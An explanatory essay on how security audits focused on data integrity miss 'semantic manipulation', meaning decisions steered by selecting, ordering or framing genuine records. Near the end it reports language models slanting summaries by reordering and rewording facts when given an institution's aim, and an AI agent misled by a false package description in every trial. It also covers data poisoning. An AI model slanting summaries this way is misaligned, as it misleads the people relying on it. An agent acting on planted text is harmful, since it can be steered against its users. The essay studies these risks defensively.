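# Why security audits of data integrity miss manipulation by selected authentic data

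## What a decision support system is and what a security audit checks

A decision support system is software that gathers, filters, ranks or summarises information for someone who must decide something. Power, Sharda and Burstein, in *Decision Support Systems*, divide these systems into five types, according to whether they are driven by communications, data, documents, knowledge or models. The definition covers plenty of everyday software as well as the management tools the name suggests.

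An analyst in a ministry starts the day by reading forty reports that a briefing tool has picked from the several thousand that arrived overnight. A person with a leaking pipe types a few words into a search engine, gets ten links on the first page and rings one of the plumbers. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software compares it with the patient's record and raises an alert if it clashes with something the patient already takes. Most prescriptions raise no alert, and the doctor learns to take the absence of one as a sign that the prescription is safe.

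Each of these people sees a small part of a large body of records, chosen by software because nobody has time to read several thousand reports. They therefore depend on the records being genuine and on the selection being fair. Security auditors have good methods for checking that records are genuine, but those methods don't check whether the selection was fair. Someone who controls the selection can push the decision one way using only genuine, unaltered records, and the system can still pass its security audit.

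### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group their aims under three headings, and the commonly used definitions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) lists them. Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the information. Integrity means guarding the information against improper change or destruction, and being able to establish where it came from. Availability means that people who need the information can get it promptly and reliably.

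The integrity heading covers whether records are genuine, which includes authenticity and non-repudiation. A record is authentic if it truly comes from its stated source and nobody has changed it since. Non-repudiation means that a person who signed or sent something cannot credibly deny it afterwards. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* collects more than twenty wordings, some noticeably broader than others, but security auditors mostly use the word to mean protection against improper change, with proof of source.

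Cawthra and colleagues consider attacks that insert, delete or modify data without authorisation. For example, a thief might edit the payroll file to raise his own salary, ransomware might scramble a company's records, or someone might add a hidden account to the login system. Each attack leaves the data different from what they were or ought to be, and an integrity check searches for that difference.

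### How an audit works

ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and judging how far an organisation fulfils the "audit criteria" (BSI, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, 2026). These criteria are the requirements the organisation is checked against, and they can come from a published standard, a law, or the organisation's own policies and plans. Staff can audit their own organisation, a customer can audit a supplier, or an outside firm can do the audit for people who will rely on its report.

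In the payroll example, the criterion might be that only current staff can open the file. The control is whatever the organisation does to meet the criterion. For example, the personnel department might tell the IT department on the day someone leaves, and IT then closes the account. For evidence, the auditor gets a list of last year's leavers and a list of open accounts, and looks for names on both. The opinion is the auditor's written conclusion. Three leavers with open accounts would be a finding. An auditor who finds none will not go on to check whether the salaries in the file are fair, because no criterion covers fairness.

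ISO counts information as audit evidence only if it is verifiable and relevant to the audit criteria, according to the 2018 wording reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit evidence*. A fact that bears on none of the criteria is therefore not audit evidence, even if it is alarming.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a manual for auditing information systems. Its June 2026 text, in GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026), has the auditor ask whether a control's design could achieve its aim, whether the control exists and is in use, and whether it worked consistently over the audit period. The auditor finds out by watching people do their jobs, asking them about it, and inspecting documents, settings and sometimes program code. Inspection includes reperformance, in which the auditor carries out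 the control again and compares the results.

GAO also requires that audit criteria be relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, and that they not lead the auditor to omit significant information. These conditions apply relative to the objectives of the particular audit. An audit whose objective is to establish that nobody tampered with the data can therefore meet them and still have no criterion for what the system shows its users.

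### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53

Three yardsticks come up again and again.

A company that handles other people's data, such as a cloud host or a payroll processor, often shows its customers a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed the scheme. AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* describes the engagement as an examination of the company's description of its own system and the controls it operates. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) groups the criteria for those controls into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity sounds relevant to the problem of a slanted display, and it covers more than integrity in the plain security sense. Linford & Co's *What is Processing Integrity and Who Needs it in their SOC 2?* quotes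 AICPA's wording, which requires processing to be "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized". But the category is optional, as KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Academy* explains, and many customers who receive a SOC 2 report will not think to check whether the company included it.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. An organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls to address them and keeps the system under review. An outside certification body then audits the system and issues a certificate. The certificate therefore covers how the organisation manages risks that it largely identified itself.

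The longest of the three is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. It is a catalogue of controls against threats including hostile attacks, human error, natural disasters and foreign intelligence services. According to the draft of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), an assessor checks whether each control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, publishes the current text of one family of controls on its page *System and Information Integrity (SI)*. That family alone has 102 controls and enhancements. SI-07, the central control for stored data, calls for tools that detect "unauthorized changes" to software, firmware and information.

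The three schemes differ in legal form and paperwork, but an auditor checking integrity under any of them examines much the same objects. Access lists name the people who may read, add or change records. Change records show who proposed, tested and approved each alteration to the software. Logs record events on the system, such as a user signing in at 9.02 or a program reading file 31. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so comparing today's hash with last year's will expose an edit. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7* includes NIST's commentary on SI-07, which names cryptographic hashes and simpler checksums as the mechanisms to use. A signer computes a digital signature from the file and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret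 key signed exactly that file.

Much of the assessor's work is confirming that the mechanisms for detecting changes exist and have been running. The assessor seldom recomputes every hash by hand. ATO Pathways, a compliance reference site, lists policies, design documents, configuration settings, integrity tools and records of past integrity scans among the items to examine.

### A hundred genuine reports

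Suppose a manufacturer buys valves from a supplier, and over several years independent inspectors have visited the supplier's factory and written 100 reports. Each inspector signed their reports, and the archive software numbered each one and stored its hash on arrival. Half the reports are favourable and half are unfavourable. The buyer deciding whether to renew the contract opens a dashboard that shows her ten of the reports, all of them favourable.

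Someone with authority over the dashboard wrote a rule that lists ten authentic reports with a rating of "satisfactory", and a colleague approved it through the normal procedure. He may have wanted the contract renewed, or he may have thought that buyers would like to see examples of good practice and never considered what else they might conclude. His motive does not affect what the auditor will do.

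She first checks the signatures. All ten verify against the inspectors' public keys, as do those on the ninety reports that the dashboard leaves out. The hashes match the ones that the archive stored on the day each report arrived, so nobody has edited the reports since then. GAO also suggests tracing a selection of data back to its source and considering whether anyone has manipulated it "from their original form". She compares the ten reports on the screen with the originals in the archive, and they are identical.

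The access lists are appropriate. Inspectors can add reports, nobody can alter or delete one, and the buyer can read the dashboard. The change records for the dashboard show that one person wrote the selection rule and a second tested and approved it before it went live. GAO wants different people in those roles so that no individual controls every stage. The logs show 100 uploads by inspectors, no deletions, and many routine reads by the dashboard.

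Of the audit's checks, the tests for missing records come closest to the problem. GAO defines completeness as the proper recording of everything that should have been recorded. All 100 inspections are in the archive, so it is complete by that definition. A sequence check looks for gaps in the numbering, and the reports run from 1 to 100 without a gap. A control total is the sum of a numerical field across a set of records, which the auditor compares before and after processing. The totals agree when the archive makes its nightly copy for the dashboard.

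If an auditor runs the sequence check on the screen instead of the archive, she finds ninety numbers missing. Any display that shows ten of 100 reports leaves out ninety, including an honest one with five favourable reports and five unfavourable ones. The check therefore gives the same result for an honest selection as for a misleading one.

The auditor could still turn to the controls on output. The SOC 2 criterion, which KirkpatrickPrice quotes, requires the company to deliver output completely, accurately and on time "in accordance with specifications". Here the specification is a list of ten satisfactory reports, and the dashboard always delivers that list. Under SP 800-53, SI-15 requires the organisation to validate that output is consistent with "the expected content", and this output is. SI-22 provides for alternative sources of information, but only where the main source is corrupted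 or unavailable, and the archive is neither. SI-18 calls for checks on completeness and relevance, but only for personal information. FedRAMP baselines, the sets of controls that cloud providers have to meet, include none of these three SP 800-53 controls, so an auditor working to one would not check them anyway.

One entry in the GAO manual, on processing that users define for themselves with tools such as spreadsheets or report writers, might lead the auditor to question the selection rule. For this kind of processing, she inspects the program code and considers whether controls prevent anyone from "inappropriately" manipulating data, and whether management oversight is adequate. She could see the word "satisfactory" in the selection rule and call that inappropriate. She probably would not, because management approved the rule, the code does what the approval describes, and GAO states that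 its illustrative controls are not criteria. She would need a law, policy or contract that forbids the rule, and the manufacturer has none.

So she writes a clean opinion, and everything in it is true.

The dashboard passes the audit because the slanted rule is also the authorised rule. If the rule's author had added it without approval, the change records would have exposed him. If the specification had called for the ten most recent reports, rerunning the query would have turned up unfavourable ones, and the auditor would have had a finding. It is plausible that a slanted rule would be authorised, because the people who decide what a dashboard shows are often the people who write its specification.

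The audit's terms do not easily describe what went wrong. Confidentiality held because nobody saw a report without permission. Integrity held in the usual sense because nobody changed, destroyed or forged a report. Availability held because the buyer could get the other ninety reports from the archive by asking, although the ten good reports on her screen give her little reason to ask. Yet she is about to renew a contract believing something about the supplier that the whole archive does not support.

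It is also hard to say whose job it was to catch this. Each inspector knows that his own report is safe, but may never see the dashboard. The archivist can vouch for all 100 reports. Security staff watch for insiders, but NIST's *Appendix A List of Acronyms* defines an insider as someone who uses authorised access in ways that "those who granted the authorization" did not approve, and here they did approve. The auditor could see the rule but had no criterion to judge it by. The display misled only the buyer, and nothing on her screen is false.

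## What "integrity" means in security models and standards

The auditor who passed the supplier dashboard used one definition of integrity. American law, engineering guidance and computer science include many others, and the dashboard does not meet all of them.

### The statute and the NIST glossary

Auditors use "integrity" to mean protection against improper change or destruction, with proof of source. This definition comes from a US federal statute in title 44 of the US Code, and most of NIST's general security guidance repeats the statute's wording.

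"Improper" is broader than "unauthorized", the word NIST uses in its guidance on cryptographic keys. Under that guidance, data have integrity if nobody has altered them in an unauthorised manner since they were created, sent or stored. If a payroll clerk who has permission to edit salaries raises her own, the change is improper, but whether it is also unauthorised depends on how carefully her employer worded the permission. The difference doesn't matter for the buyer with the dashboard, since the inspection reports are unchanged.

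Some entries in the glossary are narrower still. In a standard on codes for authenticating messages, integrity means that "received data has not been altered", with or without permission. Another entry defines it as the ability to detect even minute changes. An older one, from the *Orange Book*, the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for trusted computers, requires that the data in the machine match the source documents. The ten reports on the buyer's screen meet all three definitions.

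The entry that comes closest to describing the dashboard's fault is in NIST's guide to engineering secure systems, SP 800-160, which defines integrity as the "quality of being complete and unaltered". The definition doesn't specify what has to be complete. Each of the ten reports is complete, and so is the archive, which holds all 100. But if the buyer takes the screen for the supplier's inspection record, that record is missing ninety entries and has no integrity. An auditor could apply the definition to any of the three, but will probably examine the reports and the archive, since those are what the organisation stores and protects.

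One group of entries, for satellite navigation and similar services, defines integrity in terms of the user instead of the data. It measures how far users can trust the provider's information to be correct, and it includes the provider's ability to warn them in time when they should not rely on it. A pilot needs that warning more than proof that nobody tampered with the signal. Under this definition, purchasing software would have to warn a buyer that ten hand-picked reports are no basis for renewing a contract. But the definition doesn't cover purchasing software, and auditors of office systems don't use it.

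### Biba's model

Auditors use definitions to decide what to look for. A security model also sets out rules precise enough that someone can prove what follows from them. Kenneth Biba described an early and influential model for integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, was helping the US Air Force build a computer that people with different clearances could share.

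Existing models for such machines dealt with secrecy, and Biba gave an example they could not handle. A database of interstate transport routes is useful to many harmless programs, so everyone should be able to read it. But military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single secrecy label cannot express both requirements.

Biba took the meaning of integrity from the dictionary. A person has integrity when they behave consistently by some standard, and "no statement (or decision) about the quality of the standard is implied". In the same way, part of a computer system has integrity if it can be trusted to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. Somebody outside the system decides beforehand that the code is a good one, and the model is meant to prevent anyone from corrupting the system afterwards. By this definition the dashboard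 has integrity, because its code of behaviour is to list ten satisfactory reports and it always does so.

The model has *subjects*, which are active things such as running programs, and *objects*, which are passive things such as files. Each has an integrity level, written *il*, which reflects how much damage sabotage could do and how far people trust the subject not to do it. Biba considered several policies. The one now usually meant by "the Biba model" is the strict policy, which has three rules:

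- A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- A subject *s* may modify an object *o* only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- A subject *s* may call on another subject *t* only if il(t) ≤ il(s).

A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to a file that requires more trust than the program has.

Biba proved from the first two rules that information never moves to a higher integrity level. If program *s* reads file *a* and then writes to file *b*, the reading rule gives il(s) ≤ il(a) and the writing rule gives il(b) ≤ il(s), so il(b) ≤ il(a). If a second program reads *b* and writes to *c*, the same argument gives il(c) ≤ il(b). In a chain of any length, the last file's integrity level is therefore no higher than the first's.

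If the inspection reports, the dashboard program and the buyer's screen all have the same high integrity level, the program may read the reports and write to the screen, and the theorem correctly guarantees that nothing untrustworthy has reached the buyer. But Biba's rules only restrict the accesses that take place and never require one, so a program that may read all 100 reports may also read any ten of them and leave out the rest.

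Under another of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to match that of any less trusted object it reads. A program that reads only some of the reports therefore ends up with a level at least as high as one that reads them all. If some of the unfavourable reports came from a trainee inspector whose work has a lower level, hiding them would leave the dashboard with a higher level.

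Biba's model could still block the dashboard's use of the selection rule, because the rule is program text and Biba treated running a program as a form of reading it. If someone had given the rule a low integrity level, perhaps because its author earns commission on the supplier's sales, the strict policy would stop a high-level dashboard from using it. However, people assign the levels from outside the system, and the MITRE report acknowledges that the protection is only as good as that assignment. Here management has approved the rule, so it would probably get a high level.

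### Clark and Wilson's model

Ten years later, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that the security field had focused on the military's concern with secrecy and neglected fraud and error, which businesses feared most. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper and the debate it started.

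Clark and Wilson took their ideas from bookkeeping. The records that matter, such as ledger entries, are *constrained data items*. Only approved programs, the *transformation procedures*, may change them, and each of these must take the records from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a program must credit one account and debit another, or do neither. An *integrity verification procedure* checks that the records are in a valid state at the time it runs, as an accountant does by balancing the books. Anything that comes from outside, such as what a clerk types, is an *unconstrained data item* until a transformation procedure checks it and accepts or rejects it.

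The model has nine rules. The computer enforces four: users may reach constrained data only through the approved programs, they may run only the programs assigned to them, they must prove who they are, and only a security officer may change the assignments. People have to certify the other five. They must check that the verification procedures work, that the transformation procedures preserve validity, reject bad input and log what they do, and that the assignments separate duties properly.

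Separation of duty means that no one person controls a whole transaction. In purchasing, one employee requests the goods, another places the order, a third confirms the delivery and a fourth authorises payment. A thief who wants the firm to pay for goods that never arrived would need accomplices.

The model relies on induction. If a verification procedure shows that the records start in a valid state, and every transformation procedure preserves validity, then the records are still valid after any number of transactions. This guarantee depends on the definition of "valid", which people have to decide for each application.

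The 100 inspection reports can be treated as the constrained data items. Inspectors add them through an approved upload program, and a verification procedure recomputes the hashes and confirms that they match. The dashboard then reads ten reports and changes none, so the archive stays valid and the induction holds.

The model protects records against bad changes, and selecting records doesn't change them. Security specialists had come to treat control over modifying data as integrity and control over reading it as secrecy. Rae Burns objected to that split at a second workshop in 1989, recorded in Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989). Burns argued that for many database applications, free-form queries are no more appropriate for reading than for updating. But the objection was about access, and nobody disputes that the buyer may read inspection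 reports.

A stricter auditor might also count the screen as a constrained data item. The dashboard program would then be a transformation procedure that has to produce a valid screen. Robert Jueneman, another contributor in 1989, came close to requiring this. One of Jueneman's thirteen integrity rules for networked computers requires somebody to certify that programs correctly display "the desired human-readable output". The dashboard would pass because it displays exactly what the person who commissioned it wanted.

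### Checking records against the world

A stock ledger can add up perfectly while the shelves are half empty. Clark and Wilson therefore distinguished internal consistency, which is agreement among the records, from external consistency, which is agreement between a record and the thing it describes. A computer cannot check external consistency directly because it cannot inspect the storeroom, so they relied on separation of duty to check it indirectly. If the person who records a delivery neither ordered it nor pays for it, a false record is likely to conflict with what someone else knows.

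This was the part of the model that people found hardest to define. In October 1987, 38 specialists met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to examine the model, and one of their five working groups took "correspondence of a system to reality" as its subject. As the discussion drifted towards human nature and perception, the group narrowed the question. It proposed always testing a system against a stated *reality domain*, a chosen portion of the world. If the domain is a keypunch operator, the test is whether the operator correctly typed what was on the form. Whether the form itself was correct lies outside that domain. For a bank's current accounts, the domain might include all the tellers and several other departments, and the test would be whether the balances reflect what customers have paid in and taken out.

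Whether the supplier dashboard passes depends on the domain. It passes if the domain is the inspectors, because the archive holds what they wrote, but fails if the domain is the factory, because the buyer's screen doesn't give a true picture of it. The group advised that a domain controlling an asset should be wide enough for people to correct an error before it leaves the domain. For the dashboard, that would seem to mean including the buyer and her decision, since the damage becomes hard to undo once she signs. The group also wanted at least two people, working independently, to do the checking. If anyone had drawn the domain that widely, a second person would have compared the ten reports with the other ninety. But the group was thinking about tellers and stock counts, and it left the choice of domain to whoever does the certifying.

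Clark and Wilson replied in the same volume, agreeing that a verification procedure ought to compare data with the outside world. They added that this is hard to treat formally because counting the stock happens outside the computer. They also saw a limit that applies to decision support in general, since it is difficult to speak of the integrity of a weather forecast or an election prediction before the event happens. They wrote that the model perhaps works best only where there is an external reality to check against.

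Each inspection report describes such a reality: an inspector visited a factory on a certain day and found certain things. The buyer's belief that the supplier is reliable also concerns a reality, the supplier's general conduct, but no record states that belief. The dashboard holds ten statements about ten visits, from which the buyer infers a claim about the supplier as a whole. External consistency compares stored records with the world, so it does not cover this false claim, which was never stored.

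In a sequel published in Ruthberg and Polk, Clark and Wilson came closer to a check that would help. They wrote that certifying a program means checking both that it does what its specification requires and that the specification fits the real-world process behind it. A depreciation program that flawlessly applies the wrong formula should fail. Someone certifying the dashboard this way would ask what activity "list ten satisfactory reports" stands for. There would be no good answer if the screen were headed "Inspection history", but under "Examples of good practice" the specification would be fine, and the buyer would have had at least a hint that the reports were selected.

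They also sharpened separation of duty, arguing that having two people type in the same figures is a weak safeguard and that the duties are best split between people with substantially different motives and perspectives. On the dashboard, one employee wrote the selection rule and a colleague approved it, which formally meets the requirement. An engineer who has to deal with burst valves might have rejected the rule. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that a computer cannot tell whether two people's motives conflict, so a person has to judge. Organisations also find ways around such rules. William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's at Ernst & Whinney, described a large IBM system whose applications forbade certain combinations of authority. When an employee's job needed a forbidden combination, managers gave that employee two user names.

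### Integrity as living up to expectations

By the second workshop, in January 1989, NIST had set up a working group on data integrity under Robert Courtney, a security consultant. Murray quoted Courtney's definition, "Data has integrity when it is no worse than we think it is." The dashboard fails this test because the buyer thinks it gives a fair picture of the supplier, and it is much worse than that.

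Under the formal definition that Courtney put to the workshop, data have integrity if they "meet an a priori expectation of quality that is satisfactory and adequate" for a particular circumstance. Quality has several attributes, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. One of the workshop's groups wrote the definition as a formula. Let p₁ to pₙ be the quality levels the user expects on each attribute, and q₁ to qₙ the measured levels. The data are acceptable if qᵢ ≥ pᵢ for every *i*, so falling short on any one attribute makes them unacceptable.

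Suppose the list includes an attribute for how representative a selection is, scored as one minus the gap between the share of favourable reports on the screen and their share in the archive. The screen's share is 1 and the archive's is 0.5, so the score is 0.5. If the buyer expects at least 0.9, the dashboard fails, however well it does on everything else. The same group, which Tom Berson chaired, thought that failing a system for falling short on any single attribute was too rigid for general use. It suggested that a formula could also allow for confidence in each measurement, for instance by adding up the confidence scores of the attributes that meet expectations. On a list of six attributes with equal confidence, the dashboard would fall short on only this one and still get five sixths of the possible total.

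All this depends on someone having listed representativeness, and the workshop's lists did not include it. Viiveke Fak, of Linköping University in Sweden, proposed accuracy, completeness, timeliness, interoperability and relevance. A group that started from Fak's attributes and tested them on an example, a patient's medical record, kept the first three, struck out relevance, and added consistency, pedigree and robustness. Its notes explain completeness as "all numeric places filled", which does not cover whether the doctor is seeing all the visits that matter.

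Another group sorted integrity failures into missing, wrong and extra data, and noted whether the extent of the failure was known. Under that scheme, the buyer's screen is missing ninety reports and she does not know it. As with the auditor's sequence check, an honest selection of ten would be classified the same way, unless the screen also showed how many reports it left out.

The participants never agreed on a definition. Some disliked Courtney's because it could cover confidentiality and availability just as well, and others because it made integrity a matter of yes or no. The editors advised anyone writing about integrity to say which definition they were using. Even a definition as broad as Courtney's may not help an audit detect manipulation by selected authentic data, because an auditor can apply it only if someone has written down what the user expects.

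### Parker's attributes, processing integrity and information integrity

Donn Parker, a consultant who took part in both workshops, thought three headings were too few and in 1998 proposed six: confidentiality, possession or control, integrity, authenticity, availability and utility. In his scheme, information has integrity if it is complete and sound, even if it is incorrect. He put correctness under authenticity, so authentic information must be both genuine and factually correct. Utility means usefulness, which files lose if, for example, a firm encrypts them and loses the key.

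An auditor inclined to find fault with the dashboard could rate it worse on Parker's scheme than on the standard three headings. As with "complete and unaltered", the dashboard lacks integrity only if the information in question is the supplier's whole record. On authenticity, every report is genuine and fits the facts of one visit, but the overall impression does not fit the facts about the supplier. The dashboard is a poor guide to the buyer's decision, but it does not lack utility in Parker's sense, because the buyer can easily use the reports. Parker's idea of lost utility is information in a form that its owner cannot use.

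Processing integrity, an optional SOC 2 category, has five tests, and the dashboard looks likely to fail only one of them, "complete". It passes that one too, because the criterion for output measures completeness against the system's own specification. The specified condition for showing a report is that it is "satisfactory", so even a cryptographic proof that the screen omits no report meeting that condition would succeed.

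NIST now also uses "integrity" in a much wider sense. Its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, treats "information integrity" as a separate risk from information security. This risk covers content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction or hides its uncertainties, as well as large-scale disinformation. It is closer to the buyer's problem because it involves what people come to believe. But it mainly concerns false or unreliable content in society at large, whereas each of the buyer's ten reports is true, properly sourced and honest about what the inspector saw.

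In database work, "semantic integrity" has long meant rules about which values a record may hold, so that a month cannot be 13 and an order cannot refer to a customer who does not exist. Jueneman used "semantic" in much this way in 1989, for rules by which a program accepts or rejects its input. The phrase is the one most likely to mislead, because it sounds like the property the dashboard lacks, which is that what a screen shows should support the same conclusion as all the relevant records would. A database could enforce all its semantic integrity rules and still accept all ten of the buyer's reports, since "satisfactory" is a valid rating.

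## Misleading people with authentic data: a definition

No standard definition of integrity covers what happened to the buyer, so it needs its own name. Semantic manipulation is steering someone's decision through the selection, order or framing of authentic data. The manipulator influences how the reader interprets the records without altering any of them.

Misleading people with selected authentic data violates semantic integrity, which here does not have its database meaning. A display has semantic integrity if it supports the same conclusion as the evidence population, which is all the records relevant to the question. For the buyer, the evidence population is the archive of 100 reports.

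Communications engineers use "semantic manipulation" differently. In "semantic communications", sender and receiver save bandwidth by using shared knowledge to fill in what a message leaves out. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) uses "semantic manipulation" for attacks that corrupt this shared knowledge, often by inserting bad entries, which an integrity check might find.

### Six operations

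A curator can slant a display in at least six ways, and can combine them. Each of these works on the same 100 genuine reports:

- Selection: the screen shows ten reports, all favourable.
- Ordering: the screen lists all 100, twenty to a page and favourable ones first, so the bad news starts halfway down page three.
- Juxtaposition: the supplier's record appears beside that of the worst firm in the trade.
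- Summaries: the screen gives an average score of 6 out of 10, which hides four visits when valves burst under test.
- Thresholds: a red flag appears only when more than 60 per cent of reports are unfavourable, so this supplier never gets one.
- Defaults: the date filter opens on the last three months, which went well, and the buyer must change it to see the rest.

*AVCORP* (2026), a study of how to recognise deception, describes the general pattern as "Structuring a true account so that omitted facts lead to a false conclusion". The pattern also includes the second display, which omits nothing and would pass a test for missing records.

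Language models seem to slant summaries more by reordering and rewording facts than by omitting them. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave twelve model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three true facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model summarised the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with an aim, such as raising enrolment. When given an aim, the models rarely changed which facts they included. They mostly moved the favourable facts forward and tilted the wording, for example by changing a cost of up to $8,900 to "just $8,900".

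### From semantic attacks to cognitive hacking

Security writers have worried about attacks on meaning since the 1990s. Martin Libicki, an American defence analyst, divided attacks on computer systems into physical attacks on the hardware, syntactic attacks on the workings of the software, and semantic attacks. Libicki (1995) writes in *What Is Information Warfare?* that a system under semantic attack seems to work correctly but gives answers "at variance with reality".

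That fits the dashboard well, but Libicki's examples don't. In one, an attacker fools the seismic sensors of a nuclear plant, which shuts down for an earthquake that never happened. In another, someone feeds bad data to a server that pools doctors' experience of drugs. Libicki expected digital signatures to repel such spoofing, and human overseers to remove data that looked phony. But the inspectors' signatures are all valid, and their reports look genuine because they are genuine. The same book mentions "selective emphasis", but in a passage on propaganda, where one side talks about rising crime and the other about rising school scores.

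Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, brought the term to a wider public in 2000. *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* defined semantic attacks as those that "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". Schneier was responding to a hoax in which a press-release service received a forged e-mail announcing that the head of Emulex, a technology company, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. The service published it without checking, and Emulex's shares fell from $113 to $43. Schneier warned that "cryptographic magic wands" such as signatures would not be enough against such attacks. The warning applies better to the dashboard than to Emulex, where checking the sender would probably have stopped the hoax.

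In *Cognitive Hacking*, the Dartmouth College researchers Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2003) use that name for attacks that succeed only if they change what users perceive and do. The attacker may not need unauthorised access, and may not corrupt any hardware or software. They start from a 1981 list by the computer security researcher Carl Landwehr, which has three threats (unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding of information), and argue that it covers cognitive attacks poorly. The list doesn't cover the dashboard either, because management authorised the omissions.

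Yet in their account the attacks work "through misinformation", and nearly all of their seventeen cases involve false rumours, impersonation or vandalised websites. In 1999, for instance, three men bought shares in NEI Webworld, a bankrupt company, for 5 to 17 cents each. They posted more than 500 messages about an imaginary takeover, watched the price reach $15 within a day and made about $364,000.

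The case closest to the dashboard is search engine optimisation, in which website owners use tricks such as white text on a white background to push their pages up the rankings. Cybenko and colleagues identified the harm as the user not seeing the results that the search would otherwise have returned. Assessing semantic integrity requires much the same comparison between what the user saw and what they would have seen without the manipulation.

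The work belonged to Dartmouth's Semantic Hacking Project, which ran from 2001 to 2003 and proposed seven countermeasures. Thompson and Guillory (2025), in *The history of the semantic hacking project*, describe them, and most would clear the dashboard:

- Authenticating a source and scoring its past accuracy would clear it, because the inspectors are genuine and accurate.
- Ulam games are a way of questioning a source that tells a limited number of lies, and no inspector has lied.
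- Byzantine generals models work out whom to trust in a group that may contain traitors. There are none among the inspectors.
- Software that looks for collusion, or for one author behind several names, would find ten people who wrote independently.
- Collaborative filtering pools users' ratings of a source, so it would help only after enough buyers had been disappointed.
- Trajectory modelling compares a source's output with its past. If last year's screen showed mixed reports and this year's shows ten good ones, the jump might alert someone, but not if the screen was slanted from the start.

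Thompson and Guillory write that cognitive attacks succeed "not by hiding or falsifying data" but by steering how people understand it. In their case study, NEI Webworld, the attackers did both, inventing a takeover and keeping quiet about the bankruptcy. Read literally, the claim also excludes selection, which hides data without falsifying any.

Much of the field still focuses on falsehood. *Cognitive Hacking and the Evolution of Semantic Attacks* (2026), a literature review, describes a typical attack as one where the network delivers every packet intact but the meaning is "corrupted at its source". That description does not fit the inspectors, who are the source of the buyer's reports but did not corrupt them.

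Newer definitions of cognitive security, the protection of people's judgement from manipulation, have similar gaps. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026) defines it by how far people rely on "constructive, veridical information" to reach judgements that fit the truth. The buyer relied only on truthful information and still misjudged the supplier. The same paper quotes a definition that refers to "unauthorized influence", but management authorised the selection rule. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) adopts a definition based on an attacker's aim of manipulating perceptions and beliefs to gain an advantage. That definition could cover the dashboard, but only if the rule's author meant to mislead.

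### Neighbouring threats

Deleting the ninety reports from the archive would have had the same effect on the buyer, and security teams already have a category for deletion. In MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, *Data Manipulation* (2020) covers adversaries who "insert, delete, or manipulate data" to influence outcomes, including an organisation's decisions. Its detection advice is mainly to watch for files that are unexpectedly created, altered or deleted. The dashboard's rule does not create, alter or delete any reports.

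Data poisoning corrupts the data an AI system learns from or retrieves, for example by adding invented inspections to the data behind a model that scores suppliers. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, points out that the user may never see the corrupted material, only its effects on the system's answers. Hershkovitz lists "selective amplification" among the older practices related to poisoning, and the difference between them is indeed small. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes poisoning a body of evidence from interfering with how a system retrieves it. Interfering with retrieval is closer to semantic manipulation because it can leave every document untouched.

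Prompt injection is text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a hidden line in a report that tells the summarising software to praise the supplier. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, define it by the presence of an instruction, then study an attack that contains none. A software publisher falsely writes in its own package's description that a rival package is no longer maintained. An AI agent choosing between the two picked the attacker's package in 72 of 72 trials, and in 69 of 72 when it came with a valid signature. The description passes every integrity check, as the dashboard does, but unlike the inspection reports it contains a lie.

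Social engineering also targets people, but it gets them to compromise security. For example, a caller claiming to be from the IT department might ask the buyer for her password. The dashboard, by contrast, leads her to a bad contract without her breaking any security rule.

Disinformation is the hardest related concept to separate from semantic manipulation, because definitions of it often include misleading content as well as false content. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) argues that a focus on falsehood is too narrow, since someone can weaponise a true document "through selective disclosure". European officials now speak of foreign information manipulation and interference, which they identify more by coordinated and concealed behaviour than by whether a message is true. The DISARM Foundation's catalogue of disinformation techniques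 includes *Reframe Context*, which describes taking a real event out of its context so that an audience draws a different conclusion. This technique is semantic manipulation when someone uses it inside a system that another person relies on to make a decision.

The most similar concept is paltering, the use of truthful statements to mislead, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014) studied in *Artful Paltering*. The Harvard Gazette (2014) gives the example of President Clinton, who told an interviewer "There is not a sexual relationship" when the relationship had ended. Someone listening to a palterer knows who made the statement and can ask a follow-up question. The dashboard's author, however, only arranged other people's statements, and the buyer may not know that he exists.

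### Hard cases and the question of intent

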